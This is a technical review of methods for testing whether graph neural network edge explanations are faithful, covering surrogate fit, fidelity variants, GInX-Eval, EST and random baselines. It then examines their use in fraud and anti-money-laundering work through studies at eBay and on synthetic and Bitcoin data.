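| Surrogate | Constant | A→T | C→A | B→T | R², all eight masks | R², real graph and single removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
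| Shapley | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 71% | 80% |
| Ordinary least squares | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 86% | 90% |
| Occlusion | −2.5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 43% | 100% |

Shapley values satisfy better axioms than ordinary least squares, such as adding up to the change in output between no payments and all payments, but they fit worse. This is because least squares gives the linear function with the smallest total squared error on these masks, while the Shapley surrogate must match the network exactly on the empty and full graphs. Here the two surrogates have identical edge scores and differ only in the constant. The Shapley surrogate is exact on four masks and 1 point too high on the other four. Lowering its constant by half a point leaves an error of half a point on every mask, which cuts the total squared error from 4 to 2.

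When a joint effect needs three edges, the scores themselves differ. Suppose the logit rose by 3 only if all three payments were present. Each payment then has a Shapley value of 1, while least squares gives each 0.75, for a total of 2.25 instead of 3. Least squares explains 43% of the variance. The Shapley surrogate has an R² of −90%, worse than predicting the average every time, although its scores are all correct Shapley values. A low R² is therefore a warning against using the surrogate to predict the network's output on other graphs, but it does not mean that the scores are miscalculated.

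The last column of the table shows how much the measured fit depends on the choice of test masks. The occlusion surrogate is the worst of the three over all eight masks, but it is perfect on the real graph and the graphs with one payment missing. An investigator who asks about single payments should test on single removals. With 30 edges, about 96% of masks that keep each edge with probability one half retain between 10 and 20 edges, so an R² from such masks provides almost no information about graphs that have lost one payment. Reporting the fit separately for each number of edges kept avoids this problem.

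### Removing and keeping the reported edges

Fidelity+ measures how much the graph neural network's prediction changes when the reported edges are removed, and fidelity− measures the change when only those edges are kept. Both test the edges on the network itself rather than the surrogate. Yuan and colleagues note that measuring changes in predicted probability is more sensitive than only counting changes in predicted class.

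Some papers merge the two numbers into a characterization score, which *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives as the harmonic mean of fidelity+ and 1 − fidelity−:

2 · fidelity+ · (1 − fidelity−) / [fidelity+ + (1 − fidelity−)]

The next table applies this to T's probability of being risky.

| Reported edges | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|
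| A→T | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| A→T and C→A | 0.64 | −0.11 | 0.81 |
| A→T and B→T | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| all three | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.61 |

The two-edge explanations in the table can come from the same Shapley values. Ranking by signed value puts C→A second and gives a score of 0.81. Ranking by absolute value ties C→A with B→T, and choosing B→T lowers the score to 0.49. The result of comparing two explainers can therefore depend on how the edge scores are sorted.

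Fidelity also depends on the size of the explanation. An explanation that includes every edge always has a fidelity− of exactly 0, which looks ideal. Researchers therefore report sparsity, the share of edges that an explanation leaves out, and compare methods at equal sparsity. However, *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) drops sparsity from its measures because it can reward explanations that omit critical features. Di Mauro and colleagues plot fidelity against the number of edges removed, which avoids having to pick one size.

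The negative fidelity− in the second row is awkward too, because it raises the characterization score when the network has become more certain. Another score, which *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* calls unfaithfulness, penalises a change in either direction. It is 1 − e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities on the real graph and those on the explanation. The score is 0.09 for A→T alone and 0.06 for A→T with C→A.

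None of these numbers is well suited to comparing different networks. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* accepts logit-based scores for comparing explanations of one fixed model, but calls them unreliable across models because their outputs differ in scale. A drop of 2 in a logit is large for a network whose logits range from −3 to 3 but small for one whose logits range from −30 to 30.

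### Infidelity: testing the sizes of the scores

Fidelity depends only on which edges make the list. Infidelity, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used for RelEx, tests the scores as numbers. For a random set R of removed edges, it compares the sum of their scores with the actual fall in the output:

infidelity = average over R of [Σ score(e) − (f(G) − f(G without R))]²

where the sum covers the edges in R. Lower is better. Over all eight possible sets in the running example, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.5 and the occlusion scores have 1. If R is always a single edge, the order reverses, with 0.67 for the Shapley values and 0 for occlusion. As with R², the sampling rule decides which scores look best, so a paper that reports infidelity without its rule has left out half the result.

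Infidelity requires edge scores in the same units as the model's output. A mask that assigns 1 to A→T and C→A and 0 to B→T has an infidelity of 2 on single removals, partly because its values aren't meant to be logits. One can first multiply each explainer's scores by the constant that gives them the lowest infidelity. With this rescaling, the infidelity is 0.5 for the mask and 0.17 for the Shapley values.

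Infidelity is a squared error over random removals, so it favours methods that minimise this kind of error, including linear surrogates fitted to similar masks. A good result for GNNShap on this measure would partly duplicate what its held-out fit already shows.

### Why removal creates unfamiliar graphs

Every test so far gives the network altered graphs, and some of these may be unlike any it was trained on. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of MUTAG, where a nitro group is supposed to explain why a molecule causes mutations. The explanation has two edges, but the network was trained only on whole molecules. If the output changes when only those two edges remain, we can't tell whether the missing atoms mattered or the network handles fragments badly.

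In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) looked at how a trained network represents such fragments. Its vectors for the explanations of toxic molecules lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones, and it classified the fragments as non-toxic. They also scored the planted answers with a form of fidelity− in which 1 is perfect. The planted answers got only about 0.5 on every dataset that had them except Benzene. On one dataset of digit images, a reversed version of the planted answer, which ranked the least important edges first, beat every explainer.

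These results may mean that the measure fails on unfamiliar graphs, or that the networks rely on something other than the planted edges. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that fidelity alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), the problem is worse for fidelity+ in networks that select their own explanation, because they are never trained on the graph that remains once the explanation is removed. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) still uses both fidelity measures, but only to compare methods under the same removals. This is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, since one method's fragments can be less like the training data than another's.

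This problem may be milder in payment graphs. An account that has lost one of 30 payments probably resembles many other accounts, and some real accounts have only one payment. But an account whose only remaining payment is to a tax office might be unlike any in the training data, so it is worth checking whether the altered accounts resemble real ones.

### GInX-Eval: fine-tuning on the reduced graphs

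GInX-Eval deals with unfamiliar graphs by making them familiar:

1. Explain every graph in the training and test sets.
2. Remove the top 10% of the edges in each explanation from the graphs.
3. Fine-tune the network on the reduced training graphs and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.
4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on.

The GInX score at fraction t is 1 minus the test accuracy, so a high score means that the removed edges carried information that the network could not recover from the rest. A second score, EdgeRank, tests the order of the edges:

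EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

A 30-point drop in accuracy adds 0.3 to EdgeRank if it comes with the first tenth of the edges and 0.06 if it comes with the ninth tenth.

Amara and colleagues applied this to a dozen explainers on six datasets for classifying whole graphs, and many did no better than a random ranking. GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and most methods that train a mask generator generally did better than gradients and occlusion. He and colleagues, in contrast, found that gradients are a strong baseline. The results differ because the two tests measure different things.

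Suppose accounts A and D always pay the same people, and the network uses only the payments from A. Deleting A's payment to T (A→T) changes the original network's prediction. A fine-tuned network can learn to use D→T instead, so its accuracy holds and A→T looks uninformative. Amara and colleagues mention that correlated edges can keep accuracy level until the last of them is removed. GInX-Eval thus measures whether edges are informative for the *task*, and an explanation that correctly identifies the edges the deployed network used can fail it.

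Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite error. If an explainer tends to pick incoming payments for risky accounts and outgoing payments for ordinary ones, the network can learn during fine-tuning to predict the class from which edges are missing. Accuracy then stays high no matter how informative the removed edges were.

GInX-Eval evaluates each explainer over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation of T is right. It also takes a lot of computation, and Amara and colleagues do not propose it for routine use.

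### Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues assume that the evaluator cannot retrain the network, as is usual for a bank using a vendor's model. Their Robust Fidelity keeps the network fixed and makes smaller changes to the graph. The robust version of fidelity+ deletes each edge in the explanation with some probability, rather than deleting them all, then repeats this many times and averages the fall in output. The robust version of fidelity− does the same to the edges outside the explanation.

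Besides keeping the graphs closer to the original, partial removal can detect edges that ordinary fidelity+ misses. In the running example, fidelity+ on the logit is 3 for A→T alone and also for A→T with C→A. With a deletion probability of 0.3, the robust version is 0.9 for A→T alone and 1.32 for the pair. C→A now adds to the score because it is often deleted while A→T remains.

In experiments on synthetic and real datasets, Zheng and colleagues found that their measures agreed better than the usual ones with measures based on planted answers. This result is encouraging only if the networks used the planted edges, which is what a faithfulness test should establish. The deletion probability is also a compromise, because a low one keeps the graphs similar to those the network was trained on but rarely removes two interchangeable edges together, so both may look unimportant.

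*F-Fidelity* (2024) combines partial removal with fine-tuning. It fine-tunes the model once, on inputs with random parts masked, so the fine-tuning doesn't depend on the explanation being tested and the model can't learn the class from it. In tests on images, time series and text, it ranked explainers and deliberately degraded copies of them more accurately than earlier measures did. The tests did not include graphs, and the scores apply to the fine-tuned model. Before relying on them for the deployed network, one would want to check that both models still make the same prediction for the account in question.

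### Faithfulness measures are not interchangeable

In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) fit most of these measures into one template. To measure sufficiency, one changes the part of the graph outside the explanation and averages the effect on the output. To measure necessity, one changes the explanation itself. The measures differ in which changes they allow and how they compare the outputs. The paper proves that, for a suitable network and graph, altering the allowed changes can move an explanation's score by as much as the scale permits, so the same explanation can pass one test and fail another.

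Their scores from real networks give less reason for concern than their proof does. When the test could swap in the surroundings of another graph, explanations from the network LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and those from GSAT scored 78. When the test only deleted edges, the order reversed, with LECI at 82 and GSAT at 84. But these scores varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs, so the reversal could be noise. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that, in banking, whoever certifies an explanation as faithful should have to disclose how they tested it.

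Fidelity+ and its robust version do not change when an explanation gains edges that have no effect on the prediction, so an explainer could add many such edges without penalty. For example, suppose an explanation consists of A→T and C→A, and the explainer adds the payment B→C, which a two-layer network cannot use. Fidelity+ stays at 3 and the robust version stays at 1.32.

Azzolin and colleagues' remedy is to delete a fixed number of randomly chosen edges from the explanation. If the test deletes one edge, the average fall is (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 for the original pair and (3 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.67, for the padded version. The penalty for padding would disappear again if the number of deleted edges grew with the explanation, so they base that number on the average size of all graphs in the dataset. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations on a synthetic dataset from the top 30% of edges to the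 top 90%, robust fidelity+ rose from 18 to 21, while the new measure fell from 54 to 34.

They also show that perfect faithfulness can be worthless. An explanation is strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. If a network never maps two different neighbourhoods to the same vector, a property GIN is designed to have, the only strictly faithful explanation for a node is the entire neighbourhood within the network's reach. In the running example, each of the three payments moves the logit, so only the full list is strictly faithful. A useful explanation has to leave out some edges that matter a little, and the report should state their combined effect.

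### Explanations that score well without explaining

In a later paper, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, the same group (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) built explanations they knew to be false and checked which tests detected them. They used self-explainable networks, in which an extractor reads the whole graph and selects a subgraph, and a classifier predicts from that subgraph alone. This design is supposed to guarantee faithfulness.

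The loophole is that the extractor can encode the class in its choice of nodes. In the synthetic dataset RBGV, a graph's class depends on whether it has more red or more blue nodes. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, so these two nodes carry no information about the class. The extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn which class each of the two colors stands for, so it reaches perfect accuracy even though the explanation contains no red or blue nodes.

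Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs can reach the lowest possible error in this way. The equivalent for payments would be a model that highlights the monthly account fee when it classifies an account as risky and the interest payment when it does not, although every account has both.

They then trained three kinds of network to give chosen false explanations, such as background pixels for images of digits and punctuation for film reviews. The networks learned to do so in 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, where their explanations overlapped with the intended ones by at least 92%. Accuracy fell only slightly, for example from 80.6% to 79.6% for GSAT on the MUTAG molecules.

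Since all these explanations are false, a good test should reject all of them. The table shows the range of percentages rejected across the three kinds of network.

| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Robust fidelity− | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12–32 | 15–27 | 0–11 | 48–49 |
| Digit images | 65–93 | 38–58 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21–70 | 4–5 | 70–75 | 94–97 |
| Film reviews | 8–51 | 9–44 | 4–14 | 49–62 |

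Tests that remove the explanation do badly because the classifier does need the code it carries. Removing the violet node may change the prediction, which makes the node look necessary. Robust fidelity− does badly on RBGV because it deletes only edges, while the network counts nodes.

The last column is Azzolin and colleagues' own measure, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the rest of the graph and looks for the largest change in the prediction:

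EST(S, G) = largest change from f(G) to f(G′), over all graphs G′ that contain S and lie within G

If an explanation is true, the prediction should stay the same whichever other edges are present. Suppose the explanation of T is A→T alone. Keeping only that payment gives a logit of 0.5, so T is still risky, and the version of fidelity− that counts changes of class detects no problem. EST also tests A→T together with B→T, which gives −0.5, so it rejects the explanation. If the explanation is A→T and C→A, EST finds no added edge that changes the class, because T is risky with or without B→T.

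If 25 edges lie outside an explanation, it has over 33 million possible extensions, so in practice EST tries a sample. Azzolin and colleagues used 50 per graph, and the share rejected rose to about 65% with larger samples. EST can also reject a faithful explanation because one of the extensions is unlike the network's training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake. EST can't detect unnecessary edges in an explanation, since an explanation that contains the whole graph always passes.

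False explanations also arose without any manipulation. A network called SMGNN, trained normally on RBGV but tuned to give small explanations, was 98.9% accurate, but EST rejected 87% of its explanations. On the digit images, SMGNN often highlighted the background, while GSAT highlighted the digits and had only 2% of its explanations rejected. On the film reviews, EST rejected none of GSAT's explanations, but only because GSAT returned the entire graph every time.

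A post-hoc explainer of a fixed network can make less use of such a code, because nobody has trained the network to read it. Methods that retrain a model on the explainer's output deserve more suspicion. STORE, for instance, trains its surrogate on graphs in which the selected edges have higher weights. If the selection depends on the predicted class, the surrogate could in principle learn the class from the weights. Nobody has shown that this happens, but running EST on the original network would be a reasonable check.

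### Comparing with random edges

A fidelity of 0.3 is hard to interpret without the fidelity of randomly chosen edges for comparison. This baseline should use the same number of edges and average over many random draws. In the running example, removing one random payment lowers the logit by (3 + 2 − 1)/3, or about 1.33, on average, while removing the top-scored payment lowers it by 3.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* for eight kinds of graph model on eight node-classification datasets. For each test node, they used gradients to score the edges within two steps, then computed the characterization score for the top 10%. They subtracted the score of randomly chosen edges and multiplied by 100, so 0 means no better than chance. The table gives some results, with the spread over five training runs. GraphMAE is a GNN that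 first learns to fill in hidden node features.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | WikiCS | Elec-Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 11.6 ± 2.2 | 5.4 ± 5.7 | 23.7 ± 2.1 | 16.1 ± 5.2 |
| GAT | 11.3 ± 1.8 | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 25.8 ± 4.6 | 8.1 ± 3.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 30.2 ± 0.7 | 12.0 ± 7.9 | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 25.7 ± 5.5 |
| GraphMAE | 12.8 ± 0.2 | 6.6 ± 3.6 | 25.4 ± 1.8 | 9.1 ± 5.4 |

Averaged over all the datasets, GFT, a model pretrained on many graphs, had the largest lead over random edges, at 31.3. GraphSAGE followed with 27.2 and GIT, another pretrained model, with 24.3. The other five models had leads of 14.0 or less. Guo and colleagues conclude that only a few models consistently produce edge scores that beat chance. That conclusion seems stronger than the table supports, since every lead is positive, although the GCN's lead on CiteSeer is smaller than its spread.

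Guo and colleagues measured how strongly the logit responds to each node's features, then scored each edge by adding the values for its two ends, so the scores are not true edge gradients. In the running example, the logit responds equally to the features of A, B and C and not at all to T's, so C→A gets 2 and A→T and B→T get 1 each. The payment B→C, which has no effect, would also get 2, tying with C→A for the highest score. The experiment therefore tests this particular way of converting node scores to edge scores, and a GCN's poor results don't rule out better edge scores for it.

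A large lead doesn't necessarily mean the scores are good, either. Some networks may depend on a few edges, which makes the important ones easy to find and damaging to remove, while others depend on many. Guo and colleagues left two of the benchmark's twelve models, OFA and LLaGA, out of this test because they use node features but have no comparable gradient for each edge. An explainer that needs only outputs could still score edges for these two models.

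Random edges can be too weak a baseline. If the random draws include the idle edges that GNNShap prunes first, most of the drawn edges have no effect on the prediction, and any method that recognises idle edges will beat the baseline. A fairer baseline draws only from edges that can affect the prediction. The score from powers of the adjacency matrix, which found planted nodes without using the trained network, is a useful second baseline for the same reason.

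### Repeat runs and small changes to the graph

Explainers that sample masks or start from random values should give nearly the same scores when run again. A simple check is to repeat the explanation ten times with new seeds and report the spread of each score and how often each edge makes the top three. If two payments score 0.50 and 0.45 with a spread of 0.10, the difference is too small to rank them. The network should stay fixed across these runs. The spreads in Guo and colleagues' results come from retraining the models, and two trained networks may reach the same prediction in different ways.

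Stability can also mean that an explanation stays the same under small changes to the graph. This is desirable only if the basis for the network's prediction stays the same too. Removing C→A reduces the effect of removing A→T from 3 to 1. A faithful explainer has to report that change, which would lower its stability score, while an explainer that always picks the largest payment would get a perfect score. The test is more informative when restricted to changes that hardly affect the network, such as adding a payment that can't reach T within two layers.

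Rathee and colleagues connect the two ideas in BAGEL. Their main measure of faithfulness keeps the selected nodes and features, repeatedly replaces the remaining features with random values, and records how often the prediction stays the same. Explanations that score well are also highly stable. But random features may be as unfamiliar to the network as missing edges, so the measure doesn't resolve the question of unfamiliar inputs.

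### Agreement with planted answers

Because fidelity depends on altered graphs, *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* bases its main comparison on agreement with human annotations instead. This agreement measures plausibility, which can differ greatly from faithfulness. In their 2026 experiments, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks whose explanations very closely matched the human answer, even though the predictions also relied on attributes that the explanations left out.

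Zheng and colleagues make the distinction precise. An edge set explains the *task* if the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the true class, and it explains the *classifier* if the rest adds almost none about the predicted class. A network that always predicts "ordinary" is trivially explainable, whatever the true classes of its accounts. Zheng and colleagues prove that the two notions converge for classifiers with very low error, but only if adding edges to a graph never changes its explanation, the stability assumption that already caused problems for STORE.

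Planted answers are still useful for finding bugs. If a network is nearly perfect on a task with only one possible clue and the explainer misses that clue, something is broken. Varying the network helps separate the explainer's failures from the network's, and *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* does this with 12 explainers and eight architectures. The strictest test plants the answer in the network instead of the data, by setting the network's weights by hand as in the running example. One can then calculate the correct score of every edge and compare it with the explainer's score.

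### What each test can catch

The tests below start with the surrogate itself and then move beyond it. For a single flagged account, four checks need only the network's outputs: the held-out fit, one run on the reported edges, the random comparison and a few repeat runs.

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out fit (R²) | a surrogate that does not reproduce the network | errors on graphs unlike the test masks; a poor choice of reported edges |
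| Surrogate on the reported edges alone | effects lost through cut-offs or missing signs | the surrogate's own errors |
| Fidelity+ | reported edges that the prediction does not need | padding with idle edges; edges that can replace each other |
| Fidelity− | missing edges that the prediction needs | redundant edges; explanations that act as a code |
| Infidelity | scores of the wrong size or sign | unusual combinations that the sample rarely includes |
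| GInX-Eval | edges that carry no information for the task | whether the deployed network used the edges |
| Robust Fidelity | edges whose effect total removal hides | padding; interchangeable edges when few are deleted |
| F-Fidelity | poor rankings, with less effect from unfamiliar inputs | differences between the fine-tuned and the deployed model |
| Deleting a fixed number of reported edges | padding with idle edges | important edges left out of the explanation |
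| EST | omitted edges that can change the prediction | redundant edges; it may also reject faithful explanations |
| Random edges | scores no better than guessing | weak scores, if most random edges are idle |
| Repeat runs | scores that depend on the seed | errors that recur in every run |
| Small changes to the graph | erratic explanations | explainers that always give the same answer |
| Planted answers | failure to find a known clue | networks that use a different clue |

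## Using edge explanations in fraud, money-laundering and credit decisions

Few studies have tested edge explanations on financial data, and most of those measure plausibility by comparing the explanation with analysts' judgements or a known laundering scheme. There is much less evidence that the scores match what the network computes. This lack of evidence matters more in finance than on a citation network, because a bank may freeze an account based partly on the explanation.

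### Agreement with fraud analysts at eBay

The most detailed comparison with human judgement comes from the online marketplace eBay. *xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds a graph with five types of node: transactions, buyers, payment tokens (such as a credit card), email addresses and shipping addresses. An edge joins a transaction to each buyer, payment token or address it involves, so two purchases sent to the same address are two steps apart. The largest version has 1.1 billion nodes and 3.7 billion edges. An attention-based GNN classifies the transactions, so the target node is a purchase rather than a buyer.

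Rao and colleagues explained the predictions with a version of GNNExplainer. Five fraud experts then rated the nodes around 41 transactions, 18 of them fraudulent, by how important each node was to the prediction. The experts did not agree closely. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.77, on a scale where random ratings score about 0.

The experts rated nodes, not edges, so Rao and colleagues gave each edge the average of its two nodes' ratings, which can rank an unimportant edge as high as an important one. They then counted how many of the explainer's top edges were also among the edges with the highest averages.

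| Ranking | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.445 | 0.692 | 0.921 |
| Edge betweenness | 0.469 | 0.718 | 0.923 |
| Random | 0.127 | 0.454 | 0.791 |

The first column is the most informative, since even random rankings reach 0.791 for the top 25, presumably because many of the 41 graphs have not many more than 25 edges.

GNNExplainer clearly beats chance. But edge betweenness, which counts how many shortest paths between nodes run through an edge, does slightly better without using the trained network. We therefore can't tell from the experts' agreement with GNNExplainer whether its scores reflect the network's computation.

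Rao and colleagues also combined the two rankings into a hybrid, which they fitted on 21 of the graphs and tested on the other 20. They report that it consistently outperforms both, but for the top 5 the better hybrid scored 0.4555 and betweenness alone scored 0.4554. The largest gain, 0.811 against 0.782 for the top 10, is still small for a test on 20 graphs.

In one false alarm, the network gave a purchase a fraud probability of 0.972, but eBay's investigators concluded that the account was not fraudulent. The explainer's strongest edges included one to a shipping address with many fraudulent orders. If the network did rely on that address, the explanation was correct even though the prediction was wrong, and an investigator who saw the explanation could discount the alert.

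### Laundering rings in synthetic payments

Banks rarely know every payment in a laundering scheme, but the designers of synthetic data do. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues, 2026) uses a synthetic IBM dataset that records which payments form a ring. It contains about 5.1 million payments, of which 0.10% are illicit. The paper's GNNs classify payments, which are edges in the graph, so it explains flagged edges, whereas the methods in earlier sections explain flagged nodes.

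For each of 35 illicit payments, Shahbazi and colleagues compared the ring's edges within the graph neural network's reach with the same number of top-ranked edges. They measured overlap as the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. With their most accurate network, the overlap averaged 21.4% for GNNExplainer, 10.5% for attention weights and 1.0% for random edges. On average, about 31% of the edges GNNExplainer listed belonged to the ring, so an investigator who followed the list would spend most of the time on payments outside the ring.

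The average hides large differences between laundering patterns.

| Pattern | Share of ring within reach | Overlap, GNNExplainer | Overlap, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan-in: many accounts pay one | 100% | 34.8% | 11.6% |
| Cycle: money returns to its origin | 88% | 18.3% | 1.9% |
| Gather-scatter: fan-in, then fan-out | 100% | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Stack: money passes through layers of accounts | 24% | 4.1% | 2.1% |

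Stacks score badly partly because three-quarters of the ring lies outside the part of the graph that the network uses. No explainer could fix that, and a faithful one should not list payments that never reached the network. This limit doesn't apply to gather-scatter rings, where the attention weights did better.

Shahbazi and colleagues call this overlap faithfulness, but it measures plausibility, since they did not remove the listed edges and rerun the network. Across their three networks, the average overlap rose with accuracy, from about 12% to 14% to 21%. The more accurate networks may rely more on the rings, or GNNExplainer may work better on those networks.

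A smaller example uses Elliptic++, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions and wallets. In *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025), the network classified one wallet as fraudulent mainly because of its link to a single fraudulent transaction. The network still gave a fraud probability of 0.96 after further edges were removed, so the remaining edges were enough to sustain the prediction. However, the same transaction was also linked to five wallets that were not fraudulent, so the link may explain the prediction well but doesn't by itself distinguish fraudulent wallets from honest ones.

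### When the graph adds nothing

An explainer returns edge scores whether or not the edges improve the predictions. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (Uddin, 2026) tested whether edges improved predictions on 590,540 online card purchases, ordered by time. Each purchase received edges from up to ten earlier purchases with the same card details and up to five from the same billing region and product group. A two-layer GraphSAGE network reached an average precision of 0.376 on later purchases. The same network without edges reached 0.393, and XGBoost, a decision-tree model that uses no graph, reached 0.503.

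After correcting for multiple comparisons, Uddin concludes that this graph added no detectable value, not that it did harm. One likely reason is that the purchase's own columns already summarised the card's history, so the edges added little new information.

Uddin's explanations score the 445 columns of the purchase itself while holding the messages from neighbouring purchases fixed, so they are not edge explanations either. Uddin states that this doesn't explain what the graph structure contributes. For account T in the running example, an explanation of this kind would be empty, because T's logit comes entirely from the payments and not from T's own number.

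It is worth training a version of the model without edges before explaining any edges. If that version predicts equally well, a bank can use it and avoid judging customers by other people's behaviour.

Uddin also retrained each model with new random seeds and compared which columns mattered most. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the GNN got 0.826, the lowest of four model types. A routine retraining could therefore change the leading reasons given to a customer about the same purchase, even if the purchase's score barely changed.

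### Explaining flagged interactions under time pressure

Some detectors flag new edges that look unusual as a graph changes. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) presents X-StrGNN, an explainer for one such detector. It explains flagged edges rather than flagged nodes. For each flagged edge, it scores the surrounding edges and the last five time windows, so an analyst can see where and when the suspicious activity occurred.

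The test data were 59,835 messages between 1,899 users and included no payments. Artificial anomalies were added to the test set. The table compares X-StrGNN with three alternatives. Characterization is the combined fidelity score from the previous section, rescaled here. The time score is the effect of dropping the window the explainer picked, divided by the effect of dropping a random window, so a score of 1 is no better than chance.

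| Method | Characterization | Time score | Stability | Milliseconds per edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.201 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.340 | 1.84 | 0.405 | 1.8 |
| Separate mask for each flagged edge | 0.383 | 0.84 | 0.538 | 178 |
| X-StrGNN | 0.286 | 1.60 | 0.913 | 0.7 |

Nekka and colleagues emphasise speed and stability, where X-StrGNN leads every method except the random ranking, which needs almost no computation. But the gradient method has higher average fidelity for both edges and time windows, and it runs in under two milliseconds, which is fast enough for most uses. X-StrGNN's results varied more between training runs, so the gap in time-window fidelity could be noise.

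When Nekka and colleagues replaced the detector's trained weights with random ones, X-StrGNN's rankings still had a correlation of 0.27 with the originals, so some of their stability comes from the explainer's own training rather than from the detector.

Speed matters most when a bank must decide before a payment goes through. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a money-laundering detector that has 200 milliseconds for the whole decision, including data lookup and scoring. A mask that takes 178 milliseconds would leave only 22 for everything else. Explanations that an investigator will read the next morning have no such limit, so there is little reason to accept lower fidelity to produce them faster.

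### What makes transaction graphs hard

Fraud is rare, so many explanations concern innocent people. At eBay, 0.016% of transactions in the original stream were fraudulent. Rao and colleagues estimate that one in three flagged purchases would be fraudulent if the threshold were set to catch only a tenth of the fraud. Catching more would produce far more false alarms. Shahbazi and colleagues added a calibration step that labels payments as illicit or normal with a target reliability of 90%. It labelled 14.6% of the test payments as illicit, or about 180,000, although only 2,094 were. At that setting, roughly 99 in 100 explanations of an "illicit" label would be about a legitimate payment. Shahbazi and colleagues tested their explanations only on payments that were truly illicit.

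Hubs such as a parcel-forwarding warehouse or an employer's payroll account can link thousands of buyers or staff who are otherwise unrelated. To keep the computation manageable, many networks use only a random sample of each node's neighbours. Shahbazi and colleagues' best network sampled up to 25, 15 and 10 at successive steps. A new sample around a hub can contain different edges and produce a different score, so the bank should store the sampled graph with each alert and base the explanation on that graph.

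In a graph with several types of edge, removing an edge can also be meaningless. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* includes a withdrawal whose most influential edge connected it to the client who made it. Every withdrawal has a client, so that edge's score is based on a graph that could not exist. An investigator can learn from the score that the client's other activity mattered, but not which part. Scoring the edges between the client and their other transactions would be more useful.

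Links often duplicate each other too. A returning customer may use the same card, email and address, all of which connect a new purchase to the old ones. Removing just one of these links may not change the prediction, even if the customer's history decided it. A simple remedy is to remove all the links to that history together and report them as one reason.

Finally, people can change their links once they know what matters. Rao and colleagues describe fraudsters who "cultivate" accounts with legitimate purchases before misusing them. They also note that a guest with a new email address, an unused card and a public warehouse for delivery gives the network almost no information. In the running example, every payment from an account like B lowers T's logit by 1. Two more such payments would take the logit from 1.5 to −0.5, and T would no longer count as risky. If a bank tells T how much B's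 payment helped, it also shows T how to avoid detection.

### From scores to a stated reason

The Shapley values in the running example were 2 for A→T, 1 for C→A and −1 for B→T. To turn them into a reason, we need to know how the edges affect the decision, which depends on the threshold.

| Payment removed | T's risk | Flagged at a 50% threshold | Flagged at a 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82% | yes | yes |
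| A→T | 18% | no | no |
| C→A | 38% | no | yes |
| B→T | 92% | yes | yes |

C→A ranks second, with half the score of A→T, yet removing it alone reverses the decision at the 50% threshold. The linear surrogate did not predict this reversal. At a 30% threshold, removing C→A alone does not reverse the decision. The edge scores are the same at both thresholds, so they can't show which payments decided the outcome.

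*KONTOGRAPH* therefore prefers to tell investigators which payments would bring the score below the threshold if removed. An investigator can check such a statement against the account. For T, the wording might be:

"The model estimated this account's risk at 82%. The estimate would have been 18% without A's payment to T, or 38% without C's payment to A. Either change would bring the account below the 50% threshold. B's payment lowered the estimate, which would have been 92% without it."

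Every number here comes from running the network. For an account with several hundred payments, a surrogate's scores can help choose which payments or groups of payments to test this way.

The wording also avoids two claims that the numbers don't support. The first is that A's payment shows fraud. The runs show only that the model relied on the payment. Establishing whether such payments indicate fraud takes other evidence, such as what the payment was for or how often accounts with similar payments turn out to be fraudulent. The eBay example shows that a model can rely on a connection to a suspicious address even when the buyer is honest. An investigator who writes "received funds from a suspicious source" has gone from reporting what the model relied on to claiming that the payment itself is suspicious.

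The second unsupported claim is that cutting the link would help the customer. T took no part in C's payment to A and cannot undo it. T could refund A, but that would add a new payment to the graph without deleting the old one. The bank may also have retrained the model by the time it scores T again. Advice to a customer should therefore focus on steps the customer can take that bear on the actual risk, such as providing an invoice for A's payment.

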